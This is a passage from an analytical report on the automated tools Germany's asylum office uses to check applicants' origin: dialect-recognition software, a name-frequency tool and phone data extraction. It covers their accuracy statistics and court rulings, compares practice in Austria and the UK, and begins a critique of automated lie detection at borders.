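| Dari | 614 |

Levantine makes up half of the Arabic material. Dari, the most important variety for Persian-speaking Afghans, has the fewest recordings, with 614 to cover speakers from Herat to Kabul. The list doesn't include the recordings' lengths, the number of speakers or their home regions, so the 614 recordings could come from far fewer than 614 people.

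BAMF also trained the Arabic models on its own anonymised recordings. The government mentions no such recordings for Dari and Farsi. This is a disadvantage for Hamid, because recordings from BAMF's own phones best match the conditions in which he will speak. According to Beck, the training data was last properly checked in 2023, and BAMF has bought no new data.

BAMF's withdrawal of Pashto is puzzling because nothing in the published figures suggested a reason for it. In 2022, Pashto had a higher official recognition rate than Dari or Farsi and almost nine times as many training recordings as Dari. It should also be easier to distinguish from Persian than Dari is from Farsi.

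### How often the reports contradict applicants

DIAS has been a standard part of registration since 2018, according to the Sussex Centre for Migration Research. FIfF, a German association of computer professionals, counted about 18,500 uses in the first two years. For later years there are official figures, which come from the 2022 answer and from a second answer of November 2023, the Bundestag paper *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*:

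| Period | Analyses | Reports that did not support the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,923 | 21.3% |
| 2021 | 15,052 | 22.5% |
| 2022 | 29,632 | 22% |
| January to June 2023 | 22,947 | 19% |

BAMF ran nearly 22,000 of its 2022 analyses in the second half of the year, after it had added the new languages. If the percentage for that year applies to all analyses, about 6,500 people received a report that did not support what they had said. The government warns that officials enter these outcomes by hand and that the data have limited reliability. For 2020 and 2021, the percentages cover only people who applied in person for the first time and had no passport.

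A contradiction may be a false claim that DIAS caught, a mistake by the software, or a correct label for someone like Hamid. The breakdown by nationality helps a little to distinguish these. In the first half of 2022, 29.3 percent of reports on Syrians did not support their claimed origin, compared with 4.2 percent for Algerians and 3 percent for Moroccans. False claims could explain much of that difference. Until December 2024, Germany almost always gave protection to Syrians whose claims it examined on the merits, but it seldom gives protection to Algerians, so applicants had far more reason to pose as Syrians. The dialect labels could also explain the difference, because Algeria and Morocco lie well inside the Maghrebi area, while Syria borders Iraq and many people in its east speak Arabic that is close to Iraqi.

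The figures for Yemen and Sudan are much harder to attribute to lying. For applicants recorded as Yemeni, the share of reports that did not support the applicant rose from 8.7 percent in 2021 to 72.2 percent in the first half of 2022. For Sudanese applicants, it rose from 36 percent in 2020 to 46.2 percent in 2021 and 70.6 percent in the first half of 2022. Some fluctuation is normal in groups this small (BAMF ran fewer than 200 analyses of Yemenis and fewer than 100 of Sudanese in that half-year), but it seems unlikely that false claims among Yemeni applicants increased so much within a few months.

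A more likely cause is a change in the software or in how officials read its reports. The software has no label for Yemen or Sudan, so someone must decide whether "Gulf" or "Egyptian" supports a claim to come from either country. BAMF also retrained the Arabic models for the first time in 2021, which could have moved Yemeni speakers from one label to another. If it did, the overall recognition rate went up while the reports became much less useful for Yemenis. The government published the figures without an explanation.

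According to a government answer from 2022, the software had cost about 4 million euros by August of that year. Spending peaked at 1.04 million euros in 2019 and was 831,060 euros in 2021, or about 55 euros per analysis. FIfF cites an earlier official answer that put the cost at around 2 million euros by July 2018, but the 2022 answer gives only 1.12 million for 2017 and 2018 together. The earlier figure may have included money that BAMF had committed but not yet spent. BAMF calls itself a pioneer of digitalisation in asylum work. Tagesspiegel Background's investigation of BAMF's AI systems, *KI Einsatz beim BAMF* (2025), describes them in its headline as expensive, error-prone and seldom helpful.

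### Official recognition rates

The recognition rate is the share of test recordings that the software labels correctly. BAMF and the government have given these figures:

| When published | Language | Recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022, for 2017 to 2020 | Arabic | about 80% |
| August 2022 | Arabic | about 85% |
| August 2022 | Dari and Farsi | 73.07% |
| August 2022 | Pashto | 77.7% |
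| November 2023 | Arabic | about 87% |
| June 2026, as quoted by Beck | not broken down | "up to 85%" |

The government attributes the improvements for Arabic to retraining in 2021 and 2023. The latest figure is lower than the 2023 figure and is given as "up to", so it is a maximum. It may be a rounded version of older numbers, or performance may have declined.

Members of parliament asked for error rates by dialect and year. The government replied that no "error rate" in that sense existed, because a DIAS result is only an indication of origin. This is a poor reason, because a result that officials use as one indication among several can still be wrong, and an interviewer needs to know how often that happens.

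The answers of 2022 and 2023 leave out most of the information needed to interpret the rates. They say that BAMF measures the rates for Arabic in "overall tests", but not how many recordings these tests contain, who the speakers were or how BAMF knew their true dialect. It is also unclear whether the recordings came from applicants on office phones or from the same purchased collections as the training data. An external evaluation from 2024 might answer some of these questions, but it has not been published.

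A single accuracy figure for all Arabic can also hide large differences between dialects. If half of the test recordings were Levantine, as in the training data, DIAS could reach 85 percent overall by labelling 95 percent of Levantine speakers correctly and only 75 percent of other speakers.

How good the 73.07 percent result is for Dari and Farsi depends on what BAMF asked the software to do. If it had to choose only between the two, the result would be weak, since random guessing would get 50 percent. If it also had to rule out Pashto, Arabic and 19 background languages, the result would be more respectable, but it would be a less direct measure of how well the software distinguishes Dari from Farsi, which is the distinction that determines what Hamid's report looks like.

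Few errors in individual cases are documented. BAMF doesn't record whether a report later proved wrong, and Beck knows of no pending court case about DIAS. The best-documented failure concerns the recording rather than the label. In a 2018 Bundestag paper, opposition members described a report in their possession that the software had produced from a recording of 57.14 seconds, only 25.7 of which were speech. BAMF's instructions required at least two minutes of speech with as few interruptions as possible. The quality ratings in the newer version should make such a recording easy to spot, but staff still have to follow the advice to repeat it.

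### Tests on unfamiliar recordings

The source of BAMF's test recordings matters because open research shows that dialect recognition can be much less accurate on recordings made under conditions unlike those of the training data. NADI, an annual competition in Arabic dialect identification, tested this with out-of-domain recordings in 2026. *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the baseline system correctly labelled 81.19 percent of recordings like those in its training data, but only 28.70 percent of the out-of-domain recordings. The best competing system reached 56.15 percent.

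The organisers had trained the baseline, a neural network, on part of a collection that Elleuch and colleagues (2025) describe in *ADI-20*. The collection has 20 labels, one for each country's dialect. For the test, the organisers collected new speech from six countries, covering 18 city dialects. They told the teams that the countries were among the 20, but not which ones or how many. They wanted to prevent teams from ruling out the other countries, as teams in an ordinary competition can when they know the possible answers.

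The baseline failed because a system trained to separate labels will use any difference that separates them in the training data. If the Moroccan recordings come from a few talk shows and the Jordanian ones from online lectures, the studio, the topics and the way people speak to an audience all help to tell the two apart. Those differences don't help identify a Moroccan speaker on a bad phone line. Recognition is also harder because Arabic speakers, as Elleuch and colleagues point out, often switch between their local dialect, Modern Standard Arabic and foreign languages. The city dialects in the new test may also have differed from the speech used to represent each country in training.

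The winning team, Thakaa, combined a model of the sound with models that analysed a transcript, giving the text a weight of 30 percent. Three of the five best systems used both sound and text. A change of microphone presumably affects word choice less than acoustic details. Still, the best system misclassified more than four in ten recordings, and the organisers concluded that the task may have been too hard.

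Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled study, *Acoustic Domain Shift in Spoken Language Identification*. They built a small dataset in which they could vary the acoustic conditions, and found that a good result under familiar conditions does not reliably predict a good one under unfamiliar conditions. Training methods designed to make a system ignore the recording conditions did no better than ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the examples. The findings also held for a leading system that identifies 126 languages. The study covers languages, not dialects, but dialects differ less from one another, so acoustic disturbances should impair dialect recognition at least as much.

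DIAS should be right more than 28.70 percent of the time because its task is easier than NADI's in several ways. It has five Arabic labels where NADI has 20, and neighbouring countries often share one. Calling a Jordanian "Palestinian" is a mistake in NADI, but DIAS would label both as Levantine. DIAS also gets two minutes of speech from each person, usually about a picture and on a known phone system, and BAMF has trained its Arabic models partly on its own recordings. Under those conditions, an accuracy of 80 to 87 percent is believable for speakers from the middle of each dialect area.

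Other differences count against DIAS. Sullivan and colleagues describe i-vectors as an early stage in a field that has since moved on to newer neural networks, and even those newer systems did badly in their test. With five broad labels, the software must also assign speakers from the border between two dialect areas to one side. And an applicant who is nervous, following an interpreter's instructions and shifting towards formal Arabic in front of an official may sound quite unlike the training data, even on the same phone.

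The Dari and Farsi models are the most exposed because they apparently use only purchased recordings, which makes every Persian-speaking applicant potentially an out-of-domain case. Their official recognition rate of 73 percent was already the lowest, and the rate for real applicants could be well below that if the test recordings came from the same collections. BAMF could check this with little effort by taking applicants who produce a genuine passport after their recording and comparing their reports with their nationality and the places where they say they grew up. The sample would not be representative, because people who can obtain a passport may differ from those who can't, but it would consist of real applicants recorded on BAMF's own phones.

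### European plans

At a conference in 2020, BAMF proposed a pilot project that would build DIAS into a common European procedure for language testing, according to AlgorithmWatch. The project that followed was more modest, testing whether authorities could exchange recordings and help each other with analyses, and what legal and technical obstacles they faced. The Bundestag paper of 2022 lists Austria, Finland, Greece, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland as taking part in the discussions. BAMF sent anonymised samples to the Netherlands for linguists to examine. It demonstrated DIAS in Norway and Switzerland but gave no other country access to it, and the government said the pilot was not meant to gather training data.

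Sharing linguists is a sensible aim regardless of the software's merits. A small country may see only a handful of applicants a year who speak a given dialect, so it can hardly keep an expert for each dialect.

The IND's CELIA project distinguishes quick language indications from expert analyses. DIAS is a tool of the first kind. BAMF treats its result as a pointer for the interview and starts again with a new recording when it wants an expert opinion. No AI tool from CELIA is expected to be in use before 2028. The EUAA also plans a language platform.

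The distinction between indication and analysis is useful only if authorities keep to it. A quick indication does not need the reasoning that the UK Supreme Court demanded of language analysts, because authorities are not supposed to base a refusal on it. But when an applicant has no passport, the file may contain little evidence of where they come from other than a report of "80 percent Farsi".

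A European tool would also face a harder technical problem than DIAS. BAMF can at least train on recordings from its own phones and picture task. Software that serves several countries would have to cope with different phone systems, interpreters and instructions, and with applicants who have spent years in different places on the way. The systems in NADI failed when the domain changed in this kind of way. The developers have until 2028 to collect recordings from every participating authority and to test the tool on recordings from offices they left out of the training.

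## Names and phone data as evidence of identity and origin

Besides DIAS, its dialect software, BAMF has two tools for applicants who cannot show a passport. One checks how common the applicant's name is in different Arab countries, and the other summarises the data on the applicant's phone. Neither depends on how a person talks, so in principle either could correct a misleading dialect report. For example, Hamid sounds Iranian, but his phone might hold the numbers of a dozen relatives in Afghanistan.

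### The name tool

BAMF introduced TraLitA, its name program, partly to standardize how Arabic names are spelled in Latin letters. Many spellings are possible, and BAMF's staff had no uniform method, so the same man could be Muhammad Sharif in one file and Mohamed Cherif in another. TraLitA converts names from Arabic script by fixed rules. The government told the Bundestag in 2023 that these rules follow international guidelines for Modern Standard Arabic. BAMF uses the program when an applicant has no passport that gives an official Latin spelling. Uniform spelling helps officials see that two records belong to the same person.

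The program also estimates where the applicant comes from. It uses a collection of about a billion names to look up how often the applicant's name occurs in each Arabic-speaking country, then reports whether the name is common or rare in the country the applicant claims to come from. Under the template that Biselli and Beckmann found in BAMF's instructions, a report might describe a name as very rare in Syria but more frequent in Libya, Egypt or Morocco. The government keeps the details of the calculation secret on the grounds that they are the supplier's intellectual property.

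A name is evidence of the family's origin, which sometimes makes it a better guide to nationality than speech. A child of Syrian parents who grows up in Cairo may speak like an Egyptian, but still has a Syrian surname and usually Syrian nationality. However, many names are common across the region. Hamid has an Arabic name but is not an Arab, and BAMF would not run the program on him because the program only handles applicants of Arab background.

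Rarity is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In a country of 20 million people, 2 million might each share their name with fewer than a hundred others. Each of those names would be very rare, yet one person in ten would have one. The program could accurately report to an interviewer that any of these 2 million people has a name seldom found in their own country.

The German interior ministry said the developers had tested the system with 20,000 real names for each Arabic-speaking country. The system was right for 85 to 90 percent of Syrians and Iraqis, but for only 35 percent of applicants from the Maghreb. The ministry suggested that the historical mixing of Arabic with French and Italian might explain the low rate. With so low a rate, an interviewer has little reason to trust the system's prediction for an Algerian or a Moroccan.

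BAMF's own statistics cast doubt on the higher figure too:

| Period | Uses | Supported the applicant | Did not support the applicant | No verifiable indication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 27,385 | 26% | 25% | 49% |
| January to June 2023 | 16,654 | 24% | 27% | 49% |

In the first half of 2023, more than half of the reports with a clear result went against the applicant. In the same period, only 19 percent of DIAS reports failed to support the applicant. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups overlap but are not identical, and officials enter the results by hand. Still, a program that is right for 85 to 90 percent of Syrians and Iraqis would be unlikely to support only a quarter of all claims, unless few of the applicants came from those countries or the accuracy test was much easier than real use. The government said that no error rate existed for the program, as it had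 for DIAS.

A report that a name is unusual for the claimed country could prompt a sensible question, such as where the applicant's grandparents lived, but given these figures, it should not count as evidence of a false claim.

### From the applicant's hand to the file

Phone data extraction starts at registration, usually before anyone has interviewed the applicant about the claim. BAMF's *Auslesen mobiler Datenträger* (2024), an internal instruction to registration staff, describes the procedure as it stood in February 2024. For Hamid it would have gone as follows:

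1. A staff member asks for a valid passport or another official photo ID, such as a driving licence. An Afghan *tazkira*, the country's traditional identity paper, does not count.
2. If Hamid has none, an interpreter explains that he must hand over his phone and the codes that unlock it.
3. Staff check whether another German authority already has a document of his that it has found to be genuine. If so, he gets his phone back at once.
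4. Otherwise Hamid unlocks the phone and changes some settings, and the staff member connects it to a special computer. Software copies the data and compiles a report.
5. The computer stores the report in a protected "data vault", and Hamid gets his phone back. BAMF says it deletes the raw data as soon as the report exists.
6. If the official deciding Hamid's case wants the report, they apply to a fully qualified lawyer at BAMF, who decides whether using it is necessary and proportionate.
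7. If the lawyer releases the report, it goes into Hamid's file, and the interviewer can ask him about anything in it that conflicts with his statements.

BAMF can't take a phone by force, but if an applicant refuses to cooperate, it can discontinue the procedure or reject the application after examining it. There is no minimum age, though the instruction suggests starting with the parents' phones when a family arrives together. Applicants who say the phone belongs to someone else must still hand it over and can explain this at the interview.

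A good result depends partly on selecting the right profile for the phone's model, which has nothing to do with the applicant. If the computer can't identify the model, staff have to search by serial number or model name. As a last resort they select a generic profile, which misses relevant data and can produce an empty report. The applicant sits beside the computer during the readout but must not see the screen.

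Biselli and Beckmann describe a young Nigerian's experience of the phone readout. It took five to ten minutes, and nobody explained what would happen. He worried about private photos and videos on the phone, not knowing that staff couldn't see them, but didn't dare to ask. He had his interview the same day, and the interviewer never mentioned the phone data.

Before the EU's asylum reform of June 2026, a report stayed in the file even if it turned out to be useless. In 2019 the time limit for keeping it was ten years after the end of the case. BAMF also sent the report to the local immigration office with its decision. After the reform, BAMF issued new instructions for registration staff, which are listed in Flüchtlingsrat NRW's *Schnellinfo 07/2026* (2026).

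### What the phone data can and cannot show

The report consists mostly of statistics. The interviewer sees tables and pie charts of countries and languages, a map, and a list of account names, but not the text of any message.

| Data in the report | What it is meant to show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Country codes of contacts, calls and messages | Where the applicant's family and friends live | Relatives may have fled too; people met on the journey are also in the address book; some messaging apps use no phone numbers |
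| Languages of messages | The applicant's mother tongue or dialect | People write to helpers and landlords in other languages; the software may mislabel a language |
| Country endings of websites visited | Where the applicant gets news and services | Many sites use endings such as .com, and exiles read foreign media |
| Locations | Where the applicant has been | The map gives no dates or sources, and a photo's location may come from whoever took it |
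| Login names and email addresses | The applicant's name | Many refugees use pseudonyms because they fear surveillance |

All of this assumes that the data on the phone reflects the applicant's own history, which is often untrue. Some people buy their first smartphone in Germany, so it can't contain locations from before they arrived. Others buy a used phone whose previous owner didn't delete everything, or share one with relatives. In its training material, BAMF tells staff that a report is more meaningful the longer the applicant has used the phone and the more data it contains, but sets no minimum for either.

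In June 2019, BAMF read the phone of an Iraqi man who had owned it for about three months and said he had got it in Greece. Of his contacts, 44 percent had no recognisable country, 22 percent each were Turkish and Greek, and 6 percent each were Iraqi and Japanese. These percentages fit an address book with just 18 entries, one of them Iraqi and one Japanese. The software classified three quarters of his incoming messages as modern Greek, followed by Chinese, Japanese, Esperanto, Finnish and Dutch. The report on the phone confirmed that he had recently been in Greece, as he had said himself. His lawyer found no reference to the report in the interview or the decision.

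The language results are particularly hard to assess. The interior ministry said in 2018 that the software could distinguish 170 languages and dialects. According to a note on reports from 2019, the number is more than 90, and the software will classify a language it doesn't cover as the most similar one it does. Arabic is difficult because many people type it in Latin letters and numerals without a standard spelling. The word for "liberation", for example, can appear as *tahrir*, *ta7rir*, *t7rir* or *tahreer*. BAMF has refused to disclose the training data or the error rates, so neither an interviewer nor a judge can tell how much weight a language result deserves.

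An accurate report on Hamid's phone could still mislead. Most of his contacts, calls and locations would be in Iran because he grew up in Mashhad, which nobody disputes. A dialect report with the result "Farsi" would reflect the same upbringing, but an interviewer who already has one might take the phone report as independent confirmation that he is Iranian. Calls to relatives in Herat would be better evidence of his family's origin, although Iranians can have friends and relatives there too.

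The map would also leave out dates, the information that could help Hamid most. With dates, a cluster of locations in Herat at the right time would support his account of the visit when armed men questioned him. According to Biselli and Beckmann, the software could easily add dates, but BAMF's version shows only points on a map. This protects applicants from having their movements traced in detail, but it also removes much of the map's value as evidence. Hamid would do better to show the interviewer selected photos from the trip himself.

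Phone data are strongest when several kinds of data agree over a long period. For a woman from Cameroon, the outgoing calls, the contacts and the language of her messages all supported her claim. Years of regular contact with one country are decent evidence of ties to it, but they do not establish nationality. A lack of recorded contact proves little about someone who has lost their phone or whose family has left the country.

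### How often the reports were useful

The government has published results in several answers to parliament. The figures for 2018 and 2019 come from Biselli and Beckmann's compilation, and those for 2025 from the government's answer to the Bundestag of March 2026:

| | 2018 | January to March 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that failed technically | 26% | 23% | not given |
| Devices read | about 11,400 | 3,502 | 576 |
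| Requests to use the report | about 5,400 | 1,538 | 330 |
| Reports released or evaluated | about 3,300 | 1,236 | 324 |
| of which: no usable result | 64% | 55% | not given |
| of which: supported the applicant | 34% | 44% | not given |
| of which: contradicted the applicant | 2% | 1% | not given |

Critics often cite the 2 percent figure. *Refugee Phone Search*, a web page by Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil rights organisation that published Biselli and Beckmann's study, gives the same figure for January to October 2018. It is a share of the reports that officials used, which were only about 30 percent of the reports in that period. For the whole of 2018, it corresponds to about 66 people, or 0.6 percent of the devices read. Counting only reports with a usable result raises the share to between 5 and 6 percent. In 2019 and 2020 together, the phone data contradicted 75 applicants.

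The yield doesn't seem to have improved later. According to government figures cited by the Berlin law firm Jentsch Rechtsanwälte (2025), 73.2 percent of the evaluations in the first half of 2023 produced nothing usable. The firm puts the share of contradictions in past years at about 2 to 3 percent.

The number of contradictions may be low because few applicants lie about their origin, or because those who do lie know how to avoid detection by saying they have no phone, deleting data or bringing a different device. The government told parliament in 2018 that it knew of individual cases in which applicants had presented manipulated phones. The statistics can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many false claims the readouts missed. They also don't show how many of the contradictions were false alarms.

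BAMF now reads far fewer phones. It read 576 devices in 2025, when 74,089 first-time applicants had no identity papers, so fewer than one in a hundred of them can have had a device read. The decision-maker chooses the cases individually, and officials evaluated 56 percent of the reports, compared with 29 percent in 2018. This suggests that BAMF now mostly reads phones when someone wants the result. The government has published no breakdown of the results for 2025, so it is unknown whether the reports have also become more informative.

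### What the readouts cost and how the government defends them

In February 2017 the interior ministry expected to spend 3.2 million euros on setting up the equipment. By December 2018 it planned to spend a total of 11.2 million by the end of 2019, plus about 2.1 million a year for support. If BAMF kept to these plans, the system had cost around 13.3 million euros by the end of 2020, or more than 90,000 euros for each of the roughly 141 contradictions from 2018 to 2020, excluding staff costs. This rough estimate ignores any contradictions from 2017, but the order of magnitude is clear. An internal review based on data from 2022 estimated that the readouts required 11.2 full-time posts.

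The government objects to counting only contradictions, and argued in its answer of March 2026 that confirming an applicant's identity and nationality is just as relevant to the procedure as refuting their statements. This is a fair point, because for someone without papers a supporting report may be the only evidence apart from their own words. In 2018 about 1,100 reports supported the applicant. If confirmations count as successes, the system was useful in more than a third of the cases in which officials consulted it.

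But the fact that phone data can confirm a claim is a weaker argument for making readouts compulsory. An applicant whose phone supports the claim usually has good reason to show it voluntarily, and can choose the relevant photos and calls. Compulsory readouts add the most when applicants don't want to cooperate, but that is also when a dishonest applicant is most likely to have prepared the phone. To justify the measure, the government would need to count the cases in which a report changed an official's mind, whether for or against the applicant.

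The government also says that reading the phone early helps interviewers prepare, so that they can clear up all open points in one appointment. BAMF gained this advantage when it routinely read phones at registration, but it also copied thousands of phones whose reports nobody opened.

### German law since 2017

Germany's parliament created the power to read data from asylum applicants' phones in July 2017, in a law to enforce the obligation to leave the country. The legal scholar Tarik Tabbara writes in Humanistische Union's *Ineffektiv, aber nicht ohne Wirkung* that it was meant to help clarify, for instance, whether applicants really came from Syria or only said so to improve their chances of staying. The government expected that about 150,000 people a year could have their phones read.

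Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2021) explained in a complaint to the federal data protection commissioner that applicants without a valid passport or equivalent travel document now had to hand over any data carrier that might help establish their identity and nationality. BAMF could evaluate it only if this was necessary and no milder means would achieve the same purpose. The evaluation also had to be done by someone qualified to be a judge. Tabbara did not accept this requirement as a substitute for a court order, because lawyers at BAMF have to follow their employer's instructions.

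Another safeguard had almost no effect. The law prohibited an evaluation if it would yield *only* information from the most private sphere of a person's life, and almost every phone also contains other information.

BAMF treated missing papers as sufficient reason for a readout. It read the Cameroonian woman's phone even though she had submitted a detailed medical certificate that described her history and her reasons for fleeing. It also read the phone of Mohammad A., a Syrian whom Germany had recognised as a refugee in 2015, when it reviewed his status in 2019. He said of giving up his phone, "It felt like I was handing over my whole life." He kept his refugee status after the review.

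In May 2020 both of them and a woman from Afghanistan sued with the support of Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte. The Berlin administrative court decided the Afghan woman's case first, ruling in June 2021 that BAMF had evaluated her phone unlawfully because the legal conditions were not met. The court allowed BAMF to appeal directly to the Federal Administrative Court because of the case's general importance, and the plaintiffs suspended the other two lawsuits.

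BAMF lost again on 16 February 2023, in a dispute over what counts as "evaluating" a phone. According to the headnote of Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Voraussetzungen der Auswertung digitaler Datenträger im Asylverfahren* (2023), evaluation includes every step of data processing meant to clarify identity and nationality, beginning with the readout itself. BAMF therefore had to consider milder means before it copied anything. If evaluation began only when an official opened the report, BAMF could have copied every phone at registration and looked for milder means later.

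The court did not decide whether reading out a phone later in the procedure would violate fundamental rights. The plaintiffs had also hoped to bring the law before the Federal Constitutional Court, the only court that can strike it down. Their victory made that harder, because the judges could rule for the Afghan woman by applying the law as it stood.

BAMF responded by requiring, from 2023, that one of its lawyers assess necessity and proportionality before staff asked for the access codes, and again before anyone used the report. But staff still read the phone before the interview. Critics thought that careful questions about the applicant's home region were the obvious less intrusive alternative. The government replied that an interview did not count as one, because parliament had intended BAMF to read phones at registration.

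Parliament then changed the law, which since 27 February 2024 has treated reading out a phone and evaluating its data as separate measures. The requirement to try milder means first applies only to evaluation. A readout is allowed if the applicant has no valid passport, travel document or other suitable proof of identity. According to the explanatory notes, the early readout of phones was to remain possible. BAMF's instruction of the same month no longer includes a lawyer's check before the readout, only before the report is released.

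The amendment removed the main practical effect of the 2023 judgment, but it also helps some applicants. People with a driving licence or military ID can now avoid a readout, whereas the 2017 law mentioned only passports and equivalent travel documents. However, the duty to provide access codes expressly includes cloud services, which can hold more data than the phone itself.

Mohammad A.'s complaint to the data protection commissioner took even longer than the lawsuits. He and Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte filed it in February 2021. In 2025 the commissioner's office set out a provisional view, which Jentsch Rechtsanwälte discuss in their reply of June that year. The commissioner thought BAMF had acted unlawfully by demanding the access codes and reading and storing the data, because milder means had been available, and proposed a formal reprimand. But the commissioner did not think the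 law itself, in either version, violated EU data protection rules.

The lawyers welcomed the reprimand and asked for a ban on all further readouts. Their strongest argument rests on an October 2024 judgment of the European Court of Justice, which requires a court or an independent authority to approve access to a phone in advance if the access could seriously interfere with fundamental rights. A lawyer employed by BAMF is hardly independent. The judgment concerned a police investigation, so it doesn't automatically apply to asylum procedures. But a phone reveals just as much about an asylum seeker as about a suspect, and it would be odd to give someone who merely lacks a passport less protection than someone suspected of an offence.

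The commissioner, in a provisional position, and the Federal Administrative Court both criticised what BAMF did in one case but left the power in place. Neither has settled whether the state may copy the phones of people without papers before it has any reason to doubt them. Many of these people qualify for protection. In 2025 BAMF granted it to 44.3 percent of applicants without papers whose claims it examined on the merits, compared with 37.5 percent of all applicants.

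### Austria and the United Kingdom

Austrian law has allowed officers to copy and evaluate data from applicants' devices since September 2018. According to the text on JUSLINE, a legal database, they may do so to establish identity if the available evidence is not enough, or to find out which country is responsible for the application if they can't otherwise establish the applicant's route. Under EU rules, the responsible country is often the one through which the person entered the EU.

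Phone data are better evidence of a person's route than of their nationality. A location in Greece or a Greek SIM card is fairly direct evidence that the phone was in Greece, and officials then need only find out who was carrying it. To determine nationality, they have to infer it from a pattern of contacts. Contacts from transit countries make a German report on origin harder to interpret, but an Austrian officer tracing a route would be looking for them.

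The British Home Office, by contrast, took phones mainly to gather intelligence about people smugglers. Between April and November 2020, immigration officers searched people who had crossed the Channel in small boats and seized every phone they found. The Home Office had not published this policy, and when three asylum seekers, known as HM, MA and KH, challenged it in court, the department at first denied that it existed.

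In March 2022 the High Court in London ruled the policy unlawful. The Home Office had relied on a power to search premises, which did not allow officers to search people. Officers had also demanded PINs under threat of prosecution, without the power to do so. The court found that the seizures and the extraction of data had violated the right to private life and data protection law. A blanket policy could not be proportionate, because nobody had considered whether a particular phone was likely to contain anything useful.

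The Home Office has since obtained the powers it lacked. The Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 lets officers search irregular arrivals for electronic devices, keep the devices and copy their contents. Officers must have reasonable grounds to suspect that a device contains information about people smuggling. In principle this condition rules out the blanket approach of 2020, but an officer could argue that almost anyone who paid for a place in a small boat is likely to have a smuggler's number on their phone.

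A provision of the Illegal Migration Act 2023, which the 2025 Act left in place, requires decision-makers to treat an applicant's refusal to provide a passcode on request as damaging to the applicant's credibility. Some people may refuse because their phone would expose a lie, but others may want to protect relatives at home, intimate pictures or messages to a lawyer. Decision-makers cannot tell these reasons apart from the refusal alone.

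## Automated lie detection

Automated lie detection looks for signs of lying in a person's face, voice or gaze. In theory, an official could use it to check any statement in an asylum claim, whereas dialect software and phone reports are meant to show where an applicant comes from. So far, developers have tried it at borders only in research projects and trials on screening travellers, and no authority is known to have used it to decide asylum claims. The EU's AI Act treats such tools as high-risk in migration and asylum but does not ban them.

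### Lies, stress and credibility

Detecting a lie, detecting stress and assessing credibility are three different tasks. Even a flawless lie detector could not resolve a contradiction in Hamid's dates for the questioning in Herat if he believed what he said both times. It would detect an invented childhood in Kabul, but that would not establish his nationality. A flawless stress detector would probably register stress when he described the armed men, because if his account is true, that is the part he has most reason to find distressing.

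A credibility assessment covers more than sincerity, and the EUAA's guidance excludes demeanour from it. Software that analyses faces would bring demeanour back into the procedure, which makes sense only if the software can detect something in faces that people can't.

### The argument for a machine

The case for such software rests on four premises:

1. Lying causes inner states that honest people don't have, or have less strongly.
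2. These states produce signals that a camera or sensor can measure.
3. Other causes seldom produce the same signals.
4. A model trained on staged lies will recognise real ones.

O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018) write in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* that their program, Silent Talker, relies on stress, mental effort, the attempt to control one's own behaviour, and "duping delight", the pleasure of fooling someone. Many liars plausibly experience some of these, but honest people also try to appear honest when an interview has serious consequences, as *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) points out. Hamid would be under stress in any case, and converting dates from the Iranian calendar takes mental effort. A liar who has rehearsed a simple story may find the interview easier than Hamid does. According to *Unobtrusive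 deception detection*, a book chapter on the technology, no behaviour or physiological signal is common to all liars, because these depend on the lie, the stakes, the style of interview and who has power over whom.

The best-known theory of how lies become visible comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman. He studied videos of proven liars frame by frame and found that they could not control all their facial muscles while feeling an emotion. He concluded that very brief "microexpressions" can reveal a lie. *Borderline decisions?* (Minkin and Brandner, 2024) reviews the objections. Some psychologists think microexpressions reveal suppressed emotion, not deceit. If so, an applicant who tries not to cry while describing a killing could look like a liar. Others doubt that faces express emotions in the same way across cultures.

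In a 2003 meta-analysis of 158 possible signs of lying, including nonverbal ones, DePaulo and colleagues concluded that most were unreliable. A 2006 meta-analysis found that people without special training correctly tell lies from true statements 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Lie-detection instruments have a mixed record. O'Shea and colleagues cite a 1985 review of the polygraph, which records pulse, blood pressure and breathing. Only ten of 250 studies were rigorous enough to include. Based on those ten, the polygraph may do significantly better than chance under very narrow conditions, but with many false positives and false negatives. Voice stress analysis has done worse. In one set of experiments, it identified only 15 percent of deceptive subjects. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions spent £2.4 million on a three-year trial of a voice stress product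 before deciding that it was not useful.

Silent Talker's developers accept much of this criticism. They agree that no single gesture indicates lying, and they consider the studies of microexpressions unpersuasive as a basis for border checks. Instead, they have a neural network find combinations of about 40 signals that distinguish liars from honest people. This is reasonable, because signals that are weak individually can be informative in combination. The developers also don't have to depend on any psychologist's theory of which gestures matter. But nobody can say which combinations the network has learned to treat as signs of lying, so nobody can check whether trauma or a cultural habit would also produce them.

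Many such alternative causes apply to asylum applicants. Trauma can leave a person without visible emotion or make them suddenly distressed. Some people avoid an official's eyes out of respect. An applicant who speaks through an interpreter may look at the interpreter rather than the questioner, and has to wait while each answer is translated. If the applicant understands part of the question before the translation, their expression may change before they are expected to answer. A network trained on direct conversations would have had no examples of this behaviour in its training data. The iBorderCtrl experiment, described below, used no interpreters, and its volunteers were not describing persecution.

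Staged lies are another problem. Researchers can't ethically put volunteers in real danger of deportation, so they tell them to lie about something harmless. Some have tried to raise the stakes by paying participants who convince a professional interviewer. One team used recordings of real trials and determined who was lying from the verdicts and from testimony that police had verified. These recordings are more realistic, but a wrongful conviction would cause an honest defendant to be labelled a liar in the training data. Labels for asylum interviews would be even less reliable, because authorities seldom learn whether a claim was true.

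Minkin and Brandner concede to the developers that a tool can be useful even if the theory behind it is disputed, provided it is accurate enough. Good results on new people under realistic conditions would therefore answer much of the criticism.

### Early border trials

In 2011 the UK Border Agency ran an operational trial of a system for assessing stress, anxiety and deception at the immigration desk. Researchers had developed it with the defence company QinetiQ, using public research money. It combined facial analysis with thermal imaging, which can detect changes in skin temperature. A face can warm up for reasons other than stress, such as hurrying through an airport or having a fever.

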